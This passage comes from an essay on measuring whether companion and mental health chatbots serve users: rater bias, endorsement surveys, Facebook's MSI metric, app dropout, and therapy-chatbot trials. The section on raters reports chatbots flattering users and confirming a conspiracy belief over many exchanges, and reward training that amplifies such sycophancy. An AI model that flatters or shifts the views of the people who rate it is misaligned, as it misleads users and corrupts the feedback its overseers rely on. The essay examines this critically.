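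A more direct check is to give a model the same message with different user histories and compare its replies. Williams and colleagues did this with two nearly identical users, one described as gullible and the other as independent, and got very different advice. A company could run this test on its own model, using the kinds of conversation it trains on.

### Would better raters or longer conversations help?

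Users are poor judges of their own quarrels, so it might help to have trained annotators rate the model's responses instead. An annotator has no stake in who was right. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model also usually has no information about the annotator, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on annotators for Meta's characters, partly because users' reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

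Better judgments seem to help, but only to a degree. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, and collected 32 replies to each. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies then picked the best. Giving it more candidates to choose from did not much change how common the worrying replies were. Unlike users' ratings, the reward model did not tend to favor such conversations, but it did not make them much less common either.

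*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. Research has also found that annotators prefer sycophantic replies to correct ones a significant share of the time, and collecting more comparisons reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that annotators share. Suppose a flattering reply beats an equally good honest one 57 percent of the time because annotators enjoy agreement. A reward model trained on a million comparisons will learn that preference more precisely than one trained on a thousand. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model will score the flattering reply about 0.3 points higher, and reinforcement learning will then train the AI to seek that bonus in every reply.

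This is a good argument against collecting more of the same ratings, but not against using better-informed raters. An annotator who had also read the sister's account could judge Dana's message better, even when choosing between only two replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that earlier evidence did not establish whether the learned reward, the training method or both made sycophancy worse. Its own explanation starts with biased comparisons, and if that is right, correcting the reward should help.

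Longer conversations would give users more to judge and reduce the effect of novelty, since the appeal of warm chatbots faded over four weeks. But the ratings Sharma and colleagues studied already covered whole conversations. In some of the severe cases, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and the story became more elaborate. A longer conversation also gives the chatbot more time to change the mind of the person who will rate it.

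The users who changed their opinion had usually learned something outside the conversation, such as how an ex-partner reacted to a message. Dana can't know on Tuesday evening how her sister will react to her message, so the company would have to ask Dana again after her sister has replied.

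## Endorsement on reflection and time well spent

If the company asks Dana again after her sister has replied, it is asking whether she endorses the conversation on reflection. It could simply ask, "Would you choose to have that conversation again?" After a few hours, a flattering reply has lost some of its appeal. After a few days, she knows how her sister took the message. After some months, she can also judge the habit as a whole, and she might regret a year of evenings with the chatbot even if she thinks each one was worthwhile.

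Waiting to ask people about a conversation gives them time to forget what was said. An answer about one evening also covers about 30 replies, so it is harder to learn from than a thumbs-up on a single reply.

### Questions that sound alike

Companies and researchers approximate endorsement with several questions, and these can get different answers about the same evening. Suppose Dana stays up until one in the morning on Monday night playing a word game with the chatbot, and on Tuesday she has a painful talk with it about why she and her sister fell out.

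| Question | Monday's word game | Tuesday's talk |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: did you like it? | Yes | No |
| Perceived meaning: did it matter to you? | No | Yes |
| Regret: do you wish you had done something else? | A little | No |
| Own goals: did it fit what you want for yourself? | No, she had meant to sleep | Yes, she had been putting it off |

Asking whether she would choose the same again leaves Dana to weigh all four herself.

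The exact wording of a survey also matters. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Some had found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get significantly different answers. Others complained that people rarely answer below 4 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlative answers, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

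### The time-well-spent movement

An early measure of this kind comes from Couchsurfing, a website that matches travelers with hosts. Harris, in *How better tech could protect us from distraction*, describes how the company estimated the hours a guest and host had spent together and asked them how good the experience had been. It then subtracted the time people had spent on the website:

net good hours = positive hours together − hours on the website

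By this formula, a companion model would gain credit when Dana had a good dinner with a friend and lose credit for every hour she spent chatting with it. The formula suits products meant to help people do something outside the product. It would wrongly penalize a chatbot used by a housebound woman, because the conversation itself is the benefit.

Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist, co-founded Time Well Spent, a nonprofit that later became the Center for Humane Technology. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017), he argued that human brains are no match for the companies that design apps to demand attention. If so, people's phone use is poor evidence of what they want, and finding out requires asking them.

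### How Facebook counted meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adopted the movement's slogan. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported that the News Feed would favor what friends and family shared over posts from publishers and brands. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook but find it more valuable. According to Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after News Feed changes* (2018), time spent fell by roughly 5 percent.

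Internal documents show a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that the company feared people might eventually leave. It built the first version of a metric to optimize, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month.

The process began with real questions to users. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who responded than about how. But Facebook also set the points using experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, from which it predicted how many more posts their authors would write. Metz gives the resulting scale:

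| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 9 points (30 × 0.3), while a like earned at most about one point. Facebook had asked people which kinds of interaction they valued in general, but its formula counted interactions whether or not anyone was glad of them, so a goal based on reflection became another engagement formula.

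By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. It slowed the fall in comments and generally increased the number of daily users, and people found posts from close connections more meaningful. But publishers and political parties learned that angry posts drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the change. In 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". An internal Facebook document lists MSI among the company's "core growth metrics".

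Facebook's defense is that people exploit any optimization and that it kept correcting this one. In 2020, for example, it cut the value of the "angry" emoji to zero.

The change did little for wellbeing, at least by the measures Facebook used. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of 100,000 people that compared users who had the new ranking with a holdout group that Facebook had kept on the old one for six months. General wellbeing did not differ between the groups. If they were equal in size, the survey could have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, a third of the benefit of leaving Facebook. In another holdout test, the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent.

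Yet when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Both results could be right, because publishers wrote angrier posts for everyone, including the holdout group, and comparing two groups can't reveal a harm that affects both. Holdouts should work better for companion models, because a chatbot's replies go to one person.

### Surveys of regret and meaning

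The movement also gathered its own data. The Center for Humane Technology and Moment, an app that tracks and limits screen time, surveyed 200,000 iPhone users (Jezard, 2018, *The mobile apps we use the most may be making us unhappy*). Moment asked people each week whether they were happy with the time they had spent on each app. According to Quartz's *Your apps are making you miserable*, an app counted as time well spent if the happy users spent longer on it than the unhappy ones. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 99 percent of users were happy with about ten minutes on the meditation app Calm, while 64 percent were unhappy with about an hour a day on Facebook.

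These figures probably exaggerate regret, because people who install an app to limit their screen time tend to be worried about it already. They also don't show what would happen if someone cut back. Happy Facebook users averaged 22 minutes a day and unhappy ones 59, but a lonely evening can make someone both use Facebook for longer and feel worse.

Haidt and Rausch, in *TikTok Is Harming Children at an Industrial Scale*, report a poll of 1,006 people aged 18 to 27, in which 47 percent wished TikTok had never been invented and 50 percent said the same of X. Fortune's *Nearly half of Gen Zers wish social media never invented* adds that only 15 percent felt this way about YouTube, and that 52 percent thought social media had benefited their lives. Someone can benefit from a platform and still wish it didn't exist, like the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok. Asking Dana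 whether companion chatbots should exist would therefore be a poor way to find out whether she endorses her own use.

Regret about the amount of use is also common. In Pew Research Center's *About half of Americans say they spend too much time on their smartphone* (2026), a survey of 9,750 adults, seven in ten of those under 30 said they spend too much time on their phone, compared with a quarter of those 65 and older. Designers can't tell from these figures which part of that time people regret.

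Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, came closer by asking about single sessions. For two weeks, the phones of 45 American adults logged 86,402 app uses and interrupted about a tenth of them with brief questions. Some of these prompts, shown when people closed an app, asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how much they felt they had spent their time on something meaningful. Browsing social media without interacting scored 0.67 points lower than getting things done, and entertainment 0.56 lower. Looking up information and talking to people scored about as high as getting things done. Using an app out of habit or to pass the time, rather than for a specific goal, was associated with a rating another 0.68 points lower, or about half a standard deviation.

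Time on the same app could be well spent or not. Passive browsing made up 54 percent of the sampled uses of Facebook, and communication made up 25 percent. One man gave a session 6 out of 7 because his daughter, who had been angry with him for moving out, had finally talked to him on Facebook. An average score for the app would hide that session. Dana may likewise open the chatbot for advice on Tuesday and out of habit on Wednesday, so a company should ask her about particular conversations.

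Lukoff and colleagues studied few people and did not randomly assign how participants used their apps, so an empty afternoon may have caused both the browsing and the low rating. Participants also rated their use seconds after closing the app, before they had much chance to reflect. But in a survey at the end, they said they wanted to cut back on the same kinds of use they had found meaningless, so the immediate ratings matched their longer-term goals fairly well.

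### What people say they want to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement ranking with users' stated preferences. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each post, whether the user wanted to see posts like it.

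Twitter's algorithm greatly increased use but was hardly any better than a chronological feed at showing people what they said they wanted. Cunningham and colleagues cite data showing that users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Yet people preferred the algorithm's choices by only 0.06 standard deviations, and among political posts they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (by 0.27).

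When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by stated preferences, keeping only the ten that each person had rated highest, the simulated feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. But it was less partisan mainly because it dropped posts from the other political side, and hostility toward that side remained about as common. Users of a companion model might similarly say they want a chatbot that takes their side against their relatives. The simulation drew on only about 20 posts per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so a larger pool might have contained civil posts from the other political side that people would have welcomed.

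In a newer field experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, X and Reddit feeds for 9,386 people during the 2024 US election campaign. Each person got one of five alternative algorithms or was in a control group. Over six months, the alternatives reduced political polarization by 0.03 standard deviations without reducing engagement, but they did not change wellbeing, and participants reported more negative experiences.

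That experiment aimed mainly at benefits to society, so it is only an indirect test of endorsement as a target. *Compass* (2026) is a more direct test, since it asks people to reflect on videos while they watch and adjusts the feed to their answers. But its field study covered 15 people and 62 sessions, far too few to detect an effect on wellbeing. Even large changes to ranking usually move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. One platform at their workshop had found that narrow aims, such as reducing unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, work better. This finding is a practical argument for endorsement, because a company can ask users about one conversation and change how its chatbot handles similar ones.

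### From a few answers to a score for every reply

Most people never see a survey, so companies predict what they would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the steps for short videos:

1. Each day, Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks how well the video just shown matches the viewer's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
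2. It weights the answers to make up for people who ignore the question, and converts them to yes or no.
3. A small model learns to predict a yes, using what the ranking system already predicts about the user and the video.
4. The small model scores videos for everyone, and the ranking system promotes those with high scores and demotes those with low ones.

Han and colleagues applied the same technique to a chatbot's replies when they trained a model to predict heart reactions. To aim for endorsement instead, a company could ask Dana on Friday about Tuesday's conversation, attach her answer to the transcript, and train a reward model on many such pairs. Answers would accumulate slowly. If a service with ten million conversations a day followed up on 1 percent of them and 5 percent of the people asked replied, it would take 200 days to collect a million answers, the number of examples Han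 and colleagues used.

The predictions also add error. When Facebook's older rules of thumb identified a video as matching someone's interests, they were right 48.3 percent of the time. The new model is right 63.2 percent of the time, so more than a third of its positive predictions are still wrong. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow bell curves, the top 1 percent of replies by real endorsement would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The top 1 percent by predicted endorsement would average only 0.2 × 2.67, or 0.53, standard deviations above the mean in real endorsement. Selecting replies with such a predictor would therefore bring only a fifth of the possible gain.

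Systematic errors are worse, because more data will not average them out. The inputs to Meta's model include predictions of engagement. A predictor with no other inputs would give a satisfied Dana and a dependent Dana the same score, since the two behave identically. It would need the conversations as input to tell them apart, and even those might not show the difference. Platforms have also found that one predictor can work better for some subjects than for others. A chatbot's predictor might do well on recipes, if most of the survey answers concern them, and badly on grief. Some of this bias can be corrected. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model designed to reduce bias. Launching it on a platform cut dislikes by 2.57 percent and reports by 1.75 percent.

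A company's choice of question can also turn a survey back into an engagement metric. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested three survey questions on a large video platform, with tens of thousands of answers to each, to see which improved predictions of whether a user would return the next day.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Usage data only | 78.0% |
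| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Plus "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| Plus "How likely or unlikely are you to return" for more like this? | 83.0% |

The researchers, who work at Meta, added the question about returning to the ranking system. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent and users marked fewer videos "not interested", so the change probably improved the feed a little. But the researchers judged the three questions by how well they predicted retention. If people often return to things they don't consider worth their time, "worth your time" should predict retention badly, and that would be a reason to keep asking it. The question may also have predicted retention badly because it sets such a low bar.

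Survey ratings and engagement can improve together. When Meta tested its model of viewers' interests on more than ten million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta did not have to choose between the two, so the test doesn't show which it would prioritize if they conflicted.

### Hard cases for endorsement

Suppose Dana has tried and failed several times to stop talking to a chatbot at midnight, yet she sincerely says it is the best thing in her life and she would choose it again. A company that optimized for endorsement would count her as a success. But the chatbot may have influenced the preferences she judges it by, and she would find it painful to conclude that she had wasted a year of evenings.

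Defenders of endorsement can answer that nobody is better placed than Dana to judge her own life, and that some attachments do deserve endorsement. They can also ask her narrower questions, since she might endorse the friendship but reject the hours after midnight. And they can ask her again after a break. When researchers did this with people who had stopped using Facebook, about 80 percent said the break had been good for them. If Dana still endorsed the chatbot after a month without it, her answer would carry more weight. Asking again after a break is a good reply if she has only forgotten what her evenings used to be like, but a weaker one if the chatbot has changed her values, because a month off may not change them back.

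Endorsement can also be too harsh a test. Suppose a support chatbot persuades a man to tell his doctor how much he drinks. The treatment works, but his family finds out, and he wishes he had never had the conversation. A defender of the test would first wait, since his regret may fade as his health improves. They could also ask whether he would want a friend in his position to have the same conversation, because people can hate an experience and still think it was right. If he still rejects it after years, perhaps the chatbot did push him into something he was entitled to refuse. But waiting doesn't help when the person never sees the benefit. Someone whom a chatbot talks out of a ruinous loan never experiences the bankruptcy, and may only remember being lectured. To detect such benefits, a company would have to compare outcomes such as users' debts or health with those of a control group.

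Judging sessions one at a time can produce a milder version of this error. In interviews by Lukoff and colleagues, participants said that phone use that was meaningless in itself could still be meaningful as a "micro escape" from a bad situation. Dana might call a silly chat in a hospital waiting room a waste of time but be grateful for it when she looks back on the whole day.

Answers can also depend on when people are asked. Dana might be pleased with her angry message on Wednesday, regret it on Friday when her sister stops speaking to her, and be glad she sent it by June because the quarrel led to their first honest talk in years. Asking can itself change the answer. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who described in an interview what they wanted from a feed got one that suited them better, but they also seemed to become more demanding.

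A defender would say that people often change their answers because they know more. Dana knew more in June than on Wednesday, so her June answer deserves more weight, unless she has merely forgotten how bad the spring was. A company comparing two versions of a chatbot can also ask both groups of users the same question on the same day, so that any shift common to both groups cancels out. But some shifts affect only one version. For example, a chatbot that writes people's angry messages for them might look better than its rival after a day and worse after a week. The company could then make either version win by choosing the date after seeing the answers, so it should ask on several dates chosen before the test begins.

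## Dropout from mental health apps

Surveys on fixed dates help only if people are still there to answer them, and most people who try a mental health app stop using it within days. Some leave because it didn't help and others because they feel better, which is the purpose of a support model, but both groups look the same in usage data.

### Leaving a study and leaving an app

Eysenbach (2005), in *The Law of Attrition*, observed that in any trial of an online health tool, a substantial share of participants leave the study or stop using the tool. The paper calls the first "dropout attrition" and the second "nonusage attrition". Someone can stop using an app and still fill in every questionnaire, or keep using the app but stop filling in the questionnaires.

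An early example is MoodGYM, a website with five modules on depression. Of 19,607 people who used it on the open internet, 97 (0.5 percent) finished all five modules, compared with 41 of 182 people (22.5 percent) in a trial. Eysenbach attributes the gap to the pressure of a trial, where research assistants contact participants. The researchers could still reach about three quarters of the MoodGYM group after six weeks, so most of those who stopped using the course were still in the study.

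Neither kind of attrition shows why a person stopped. Christensen and Mackinnon (2006), in *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, pointed out that many young people don't recognize "lousy feelings" as depression or anxiety. A short visit to a website can give them a name for the problem, and one module may be all they wanted. Christensen and Mackinnon called people who leave early with what they came for "e-attainers". Eysenbach (2006), in *The Law of Attrition Revisited – Author's Reply*, agreed with much of this but wanted researchers to report attrition prominently, because some seemed to be hiding it for fear that journals would reject their work.

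### How many people stop

The best-known figures on everyday use are now dated. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) used data from 2017 and 2018 on 93 popular Android apps, 59 of which had retention figures. In the median app, 69 percent of new users came back the next day, 3.9 percent opened the app on day 15, and 3.3 percent opened it on day 30.

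These percentages count only people who opened the app on that day. If everyone used an app once a week, about 14 percent would open it on any given day. People also abandon most other apps. *Smartphones in mental health*, a review, cites a retention figure of 4 percent after 90 days for apps of all kinds in 2016.

Breathing exercise apps had the lowest retention, with a median of zero on day 30. Baumel and colleagues suggest that people may stop opening such an app once they have learned the exercise. If so, an app that teaches its skill in ten minutes would have the same retention curve as one that people find useless. The data were anonymous and covered only usage, so the researchers could not check why people stopped.

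Trials lose far fewer people. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (2026) covers 169 trials, which lasted six weeks on average. Dropout averaged 28.0 percent in the app groups and 23.7 percent in the comparison groups. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (2025) reports dropout of no more than 20 percent for most disorders, but finds that dropout was often higher in the treatment groups.

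Published averages probably understate dropout, because researchers who lose most of their participants may never publish. If there were one unpublished trial with 70 percent dropout for every three published trials with 28 percent, the true average would be 38.5 percent. Meta-analysts can try to correct for this by estimating how many trials are missing, but the result depends on their assumptions about those trials.

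Newer evidence on routine use comes from Germany, where doctors can prescribe certified apps and public insurers pay for them. Höfer, Wasem and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Health Applications for Mental Disorders in Germany Among Users and Nonusers*, surveyed people who had received an activation code for a mental health app. Of the 700 who answered the question, 58 percent said they had finished the program. That is far above MoodGYM's 0.5 percent, but a prescription probably selects for people who mean to use the app. Only 38.5 percent of those invited took part, and people who finished the program may have been more likely to reply.

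| Evidence | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MoodGYM on the open internet (history) | Finished all five modules | 0.5% |
| 59 popular apps, 2017–18 (history) | Opened the app on day 30 | 3.3% (median) |
| 169 trials, 2026 review | Did not drop out of the app group | 72% |
| Prescribed apps in Germany, 2024 survey | Said they had finished the program | 58% |

Headlines such as "97 percent of users quit" and "72 percent stay" could therefore both be true of the same app.

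### Why people stop

Höfer and colleagues also asked people who had not finished, or were unsure whether they had, about their reasons. Respondents could agree with several.

| Reason for stopping | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Lacked motivation | 56% |
| Could not personalize the app enough | 45% |
| Was going through an acute phase of the disorder | 44% |
| Noticed no effect | 39% |
| Had already achieved the desired effect | 18% |

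Another 17 percent said that the last reason partly applied.

Borghouts, Eikey and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Associated With the Use of the Mindfulness Meditation App Headspace*, studied a program that gave nearly 100,000 Californians the app for free. Among 570 people who said why they stopped using it, 35 percent were already using other ways to look after their mental health, 13 percent no longer needed it, and 8 percent did not find it useful. People who still used Headspace were more likely to be distressed than those who did not, which makes sense if people stop when they feel better. But only about 3 percent of those invited completed the survey, and three quarters of respondents were current users, so the survey is weak evidence about the typical person who left.

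Christensen and Mackinnon were right that some people who leave early have got what they needed. In these two surveys, they made up between an eighth and a fifth of those who stopped early, or up to a third counting the German respondents for whom this was partly true. A company would therefore be wrong to assume that everyone who leaves has recovered.

The German survey also suggests that some people leave because they are too ill to continue. In *Reasons for non-participation and dropout in a longitudinal study* (2025), 6 of 17 psychiatric outpatients who dropped out of an app study said their health complaints were too severe. Such dropout can distort a trial's results. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (2025), more people had dropped out of the chatbot group than the control group by the one-month follow-up. Those who left had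 averaged 9.6 on the PHQ-9 depression scale at the start, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed. If researchers compared only the people who remained, the chatbot could look effective because its more depressed users had left. The trial had no exit survey, so their reasons for leaving are unknown.

### The case for more engagement

Mental health apps can't help people who don't use them. *User Experience, Engagement, and Popularity in Mental Health Apps* (2022) calls engagement the biggest challenge these apps face, and cites estimates that most publicly available apps for depression and anxiety have almost no active users. If an app offers eight weekly lessons and 3 percent of people open it on day 30, few can be on course to finish. People who leave within a minute probably haven't learned skills such as managing panic attacks.

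Studies of individual apps seem to support this. Borghouts and colleagues cite earlier trials in which Headspace reduced depressive symptoms and distress only in participants who used it often. A company could reasonably conclude that it should get infrequent users to use its app more.

But people who use an app often differ from people who don't. They may have more free time, a partner who encourages them, or milder symptoms. Depression reduces motivation, so a person who starts to recover for some other reason may have the energy to finish the course. People who finish would then have better scores than people who drop out, even if the lessons had no effect.

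### Dose and response in therapy

Psychotherapy researchers have argued for decades about whether more sessions lead to better results. In 1986, a group led by Kenneth Howard treated each session as a dose of medicine. According to *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?*, a literature review, the group estimated that about half of patients had measurably improved by session 8 and three quarters by session 26. On this view, every session helps, but less than the one before.

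Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, found the opposite pattern when they grouped clients by how many sessions they attended. Among 1,472 clients whose initial scores were in the clinical range, 88 percent of those who attended one session made a reliable and clinically significant improvement, compared with 62 percent of those who attended 12. The researchers suggest that people end therapy when they reach a "good enough level", so those who improve quickly leave earlier.

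Clients who stay in therapy longer can have a lower recovery rate even if therapy always helps. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 of 100 clients respond fast. Of these, 54 recover within two sessions, and all 60 then leave. The other 40 respond slowly and stay for twelve sessions. None of them has recovered after two sessions, but 24 have after twelve. The recovery rate is then 90 percent for clients who had two sessions and 60 percent for those who had twelve, yet 24 fewer clients would recover if the clinic cut everyone off at two.

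The 88 percent may also be too high, because calculating improvement requires a questionnaire at the end, and clients who leave dissatisfied are unlikely to fill one in. A later and larger study has a similar weakness. Stiles, Barkham and Wheeler, in *Duration of psychological therapy*, used records from 50 British services over 12 years and found that about 60 percent of patients in the sample made a reliable and clinically significant improvement. *Duration of psychotherapy has little association with outcome*, a commentary, notes that the sample included only people whose therapy had a planned ending and left out 4,716 who had stopped without one. The good-enough level is a convincing account of people who agree with their therapist to finish, but it may not describe people who delete an app.

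Payne, Stringer and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions*, explain that routine records can't settle the dispute because the number of sessions may affect how well patients do, but how well they are doing also affects the number of sessions. Random assignment can separate these effects. For example, a company could send reminders to a random half of its users. If the reminders raise the average from three lessons to four and lower depression scores by 0.2 points, the extra lesson lowers scores by about 0.2 points. This assumes that each lesson helps equally and that the reminders affect mood only through the lessons. The second assumption would be false if the reminders themselves comforted or annoyed people.

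Even then, lessons and minutes are rough measures of treatment. In *Beyond Usage Time*, Meyer, Betz and colleagues (2026) compare time in an app to time spent holding a pill. Suppose a woman with insomnia opens a lesson, works through it, learns to get up at the same hour every day, and then does so for a month. Usage data mainly show that she opened the lesson, while most of the benefit comes from the month of getting up at a regular hour. Once she has the habit, she needs the app less. Meyer and colleagues therefore favor "effective engagement", or enough use to produce the intended benefit, over maximum use. They cite a large analysis in which people who used a program heavily at first but soon stopped showed greater improvement than groups that used it more overall.

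Three of the four authors work for GAIA, a company that makes such programs, and any maker would benefit if regulators stopped treating low use as failure. The argument is still sound, but it doesn't justify assuming that an inactive user is practicing what they learned. Meyer and colleagues propose checking this with short tests of whether people have mastered a skill and brief questions about whether they use it in daily life.

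### Trials of therapy chatbots

People do use chatbots built on language models. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults to Therabot or a waiting list. Each had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The app prompted people daily for four weeks, then remained available without prompts for another four.

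Ninety-five percent of the Therabot group used it, sending an average of 260 messages over a total of about six hours. All three kinds of patient improved significantly more than those on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average falls from the start of the trial of 51 percent in symptoms of depression, 31 percent in symptoms of anxiety, and 19 percent in concerns about body image and weight. Some of that change would have happened anyway, so the comparison with the waiting list is better evidence that Therabot helped.

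The six hours is less than Dana spends with her chatbot in a week. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, was surprised that people would "almost treat the software like a friend", often starting conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. So a support model can attract the kind of use that companion apps seek and still do people good. Staff also had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

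The trial shows that having Therabot was better than waiting. It doesn't show that the hours of conversation helped, since a leaflet might also have been better than waiting. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, came closer to testing whether conversation helps. CBT teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. The researchers randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to a chatbot app called Limbic Care or to a digital workbook with the same course. They paid participants to answer weekly surveys, but not to use the app or workbook.

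| Over six weeks | Chatbot app | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 61 | 16 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7 points) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9 points) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Answered the final survey | 83% | 83% |

The app group used their material almost four times as long as the comparison group but improved no faster. This finding is more believable because Limbic, the app's maker, was involved in the research and had hoped for a better result.

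In the same trial, random assignment increased use, but symptoms did not fall any further. Within each group, though, people who used their material for longer than the median improved faster than the rest. The usual comparison of heavier and lighter users can therefore mislead a company into trying to increase use.

The result has other possible explanations. Chatting takes longer than reading, so an hour with the app may contain no more therapy than a quarter of an hour with the workbook. A tenth of the workbook group printed the workbook, and the researchers couldn't track use on paper. Everyone received some treatment, so the trial can't rule out that both groups improved mostly because time passed. Participants who used the app's guided sessions improved more in anxiety and daily functioning, but they had chosen those sessions themselves, so the sessions may not have caused the difference,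 and another trial could test whether they did.

People also stopped using the products without dropping out of the study. By the last week, people opened the app once on average and the workbook only 0.2 times, but 83 percent of both groups still answered the survey. Researchers can evidently follow people who have stopped using a product if they pay them for answering surveys rather than for using it.

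### Two apps with 1,000 users each

Suppose that 1,000 people start each of two support apps, with these invented results after three months:

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Recover and leave | 300 | 100 |
| Leave without improving | 500 | 500 |
| Stay, not yet recovered | 200 | 400 |
| Retention | 20% | 40% |
| Recovery | 30% | 10% |

B retains twice as many users as A, but three times as many people recover with A. A company that compared them in an A/B test and shipped the version with more active users would have 200 fewer recoveries for every 1,000 people who started.

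A symptom survey inside each app would not reveal the mistake. It would reach 200 people on A and 400 on B, none of whom has recovered, so both apps would look equally ineffective.

B's users may recover more slowly. But if the same share of remaining users eventually recovers on both apps, B can match A only if all of them do. B could overtake A if it worked much better for its long-term users, for example if more than half of them recovered and none of A's did. So the company should check again after six months before it drops B.

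Rewarding departures would be no better than rewarding retention. An app that crashed on opening might lose 990 of its 1,000 users, and it would then score higher than either A or B. The two apps differ in the share of leavers who had recovered, which was three in eight for A and one in six for B.

### Making departures interpretable

The easiest improvement is to ask people why they are leaving. The app could put this one question to anyone who cancels, and email it to anyone who hasn't used it for two weeks. It should let people choose several reasons, as the German survey did, including both "I feel better" and "I feel too unwell to continue". The app should offer human help to anyone who chooses the second. The question must also be easy to skip, so that it doesn't become another way to keep people from leaving.

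Many people will ignore the exit question, and those who say they feel better may only be being polite or having a good week. So the company should also measure symptoms in a random sample of everyone who started using the app, including those who have left, by sending them all the same questionnaire on the same date.

A high response rate matters more here than a large sample. Suppose the true recovery rate is 30 percent and people who have recovered are as likely to answer as anyone else, though the company can't know this. If it writes to all 1,000 starters and 600 reply, 180 will report recovery. Since the other 400 might all have recovered or none of them might, the true figure could be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. If the company instead picks 300 starters at random and pays them enough that 270 reply, 81 will report recovery, and the range for those 300 will be 27 to 37 percent.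 Sampling adds a margin of about five points either way, but the range is still much narrower than before. The company also needs a randomly chosen comparison group, because if 10 percent of people recover within three months without any app, B has achieved nothing.

If the user and the app agree on a goal at the start, such as eight lessons or a PHQ-9 score below 5 on two occasions two weeks apart, anyone who reaches it and leaves has finished rather than quit. This makes program completion a better signal than retention, but a company could raise completion by making the course shorter or easier. Counting only lessons would also treat someone who recovers after three of them as a failure. A symptom goal avoids that, as long as someone outside the conversation collects the scores. Elapsed time is a poor substitute for either goal. German prescriptions usually run for 90 days, yet only 28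 percent of those who said they had completed their program had actively used it for more than 12 weeks.

An app should keep a person's account open after they reach the end point. In *The Ins and Outs of an Online Bipolar Education Program* (2010), some people stopped because their mood had stabilized, and several planned to return to the material if they became depressed again. If one of them comes back a year later, usage data will show a regained user, so the company would need to ask whether the person has relapsed or only wants to look something up.

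## Scores for conduct against written standards

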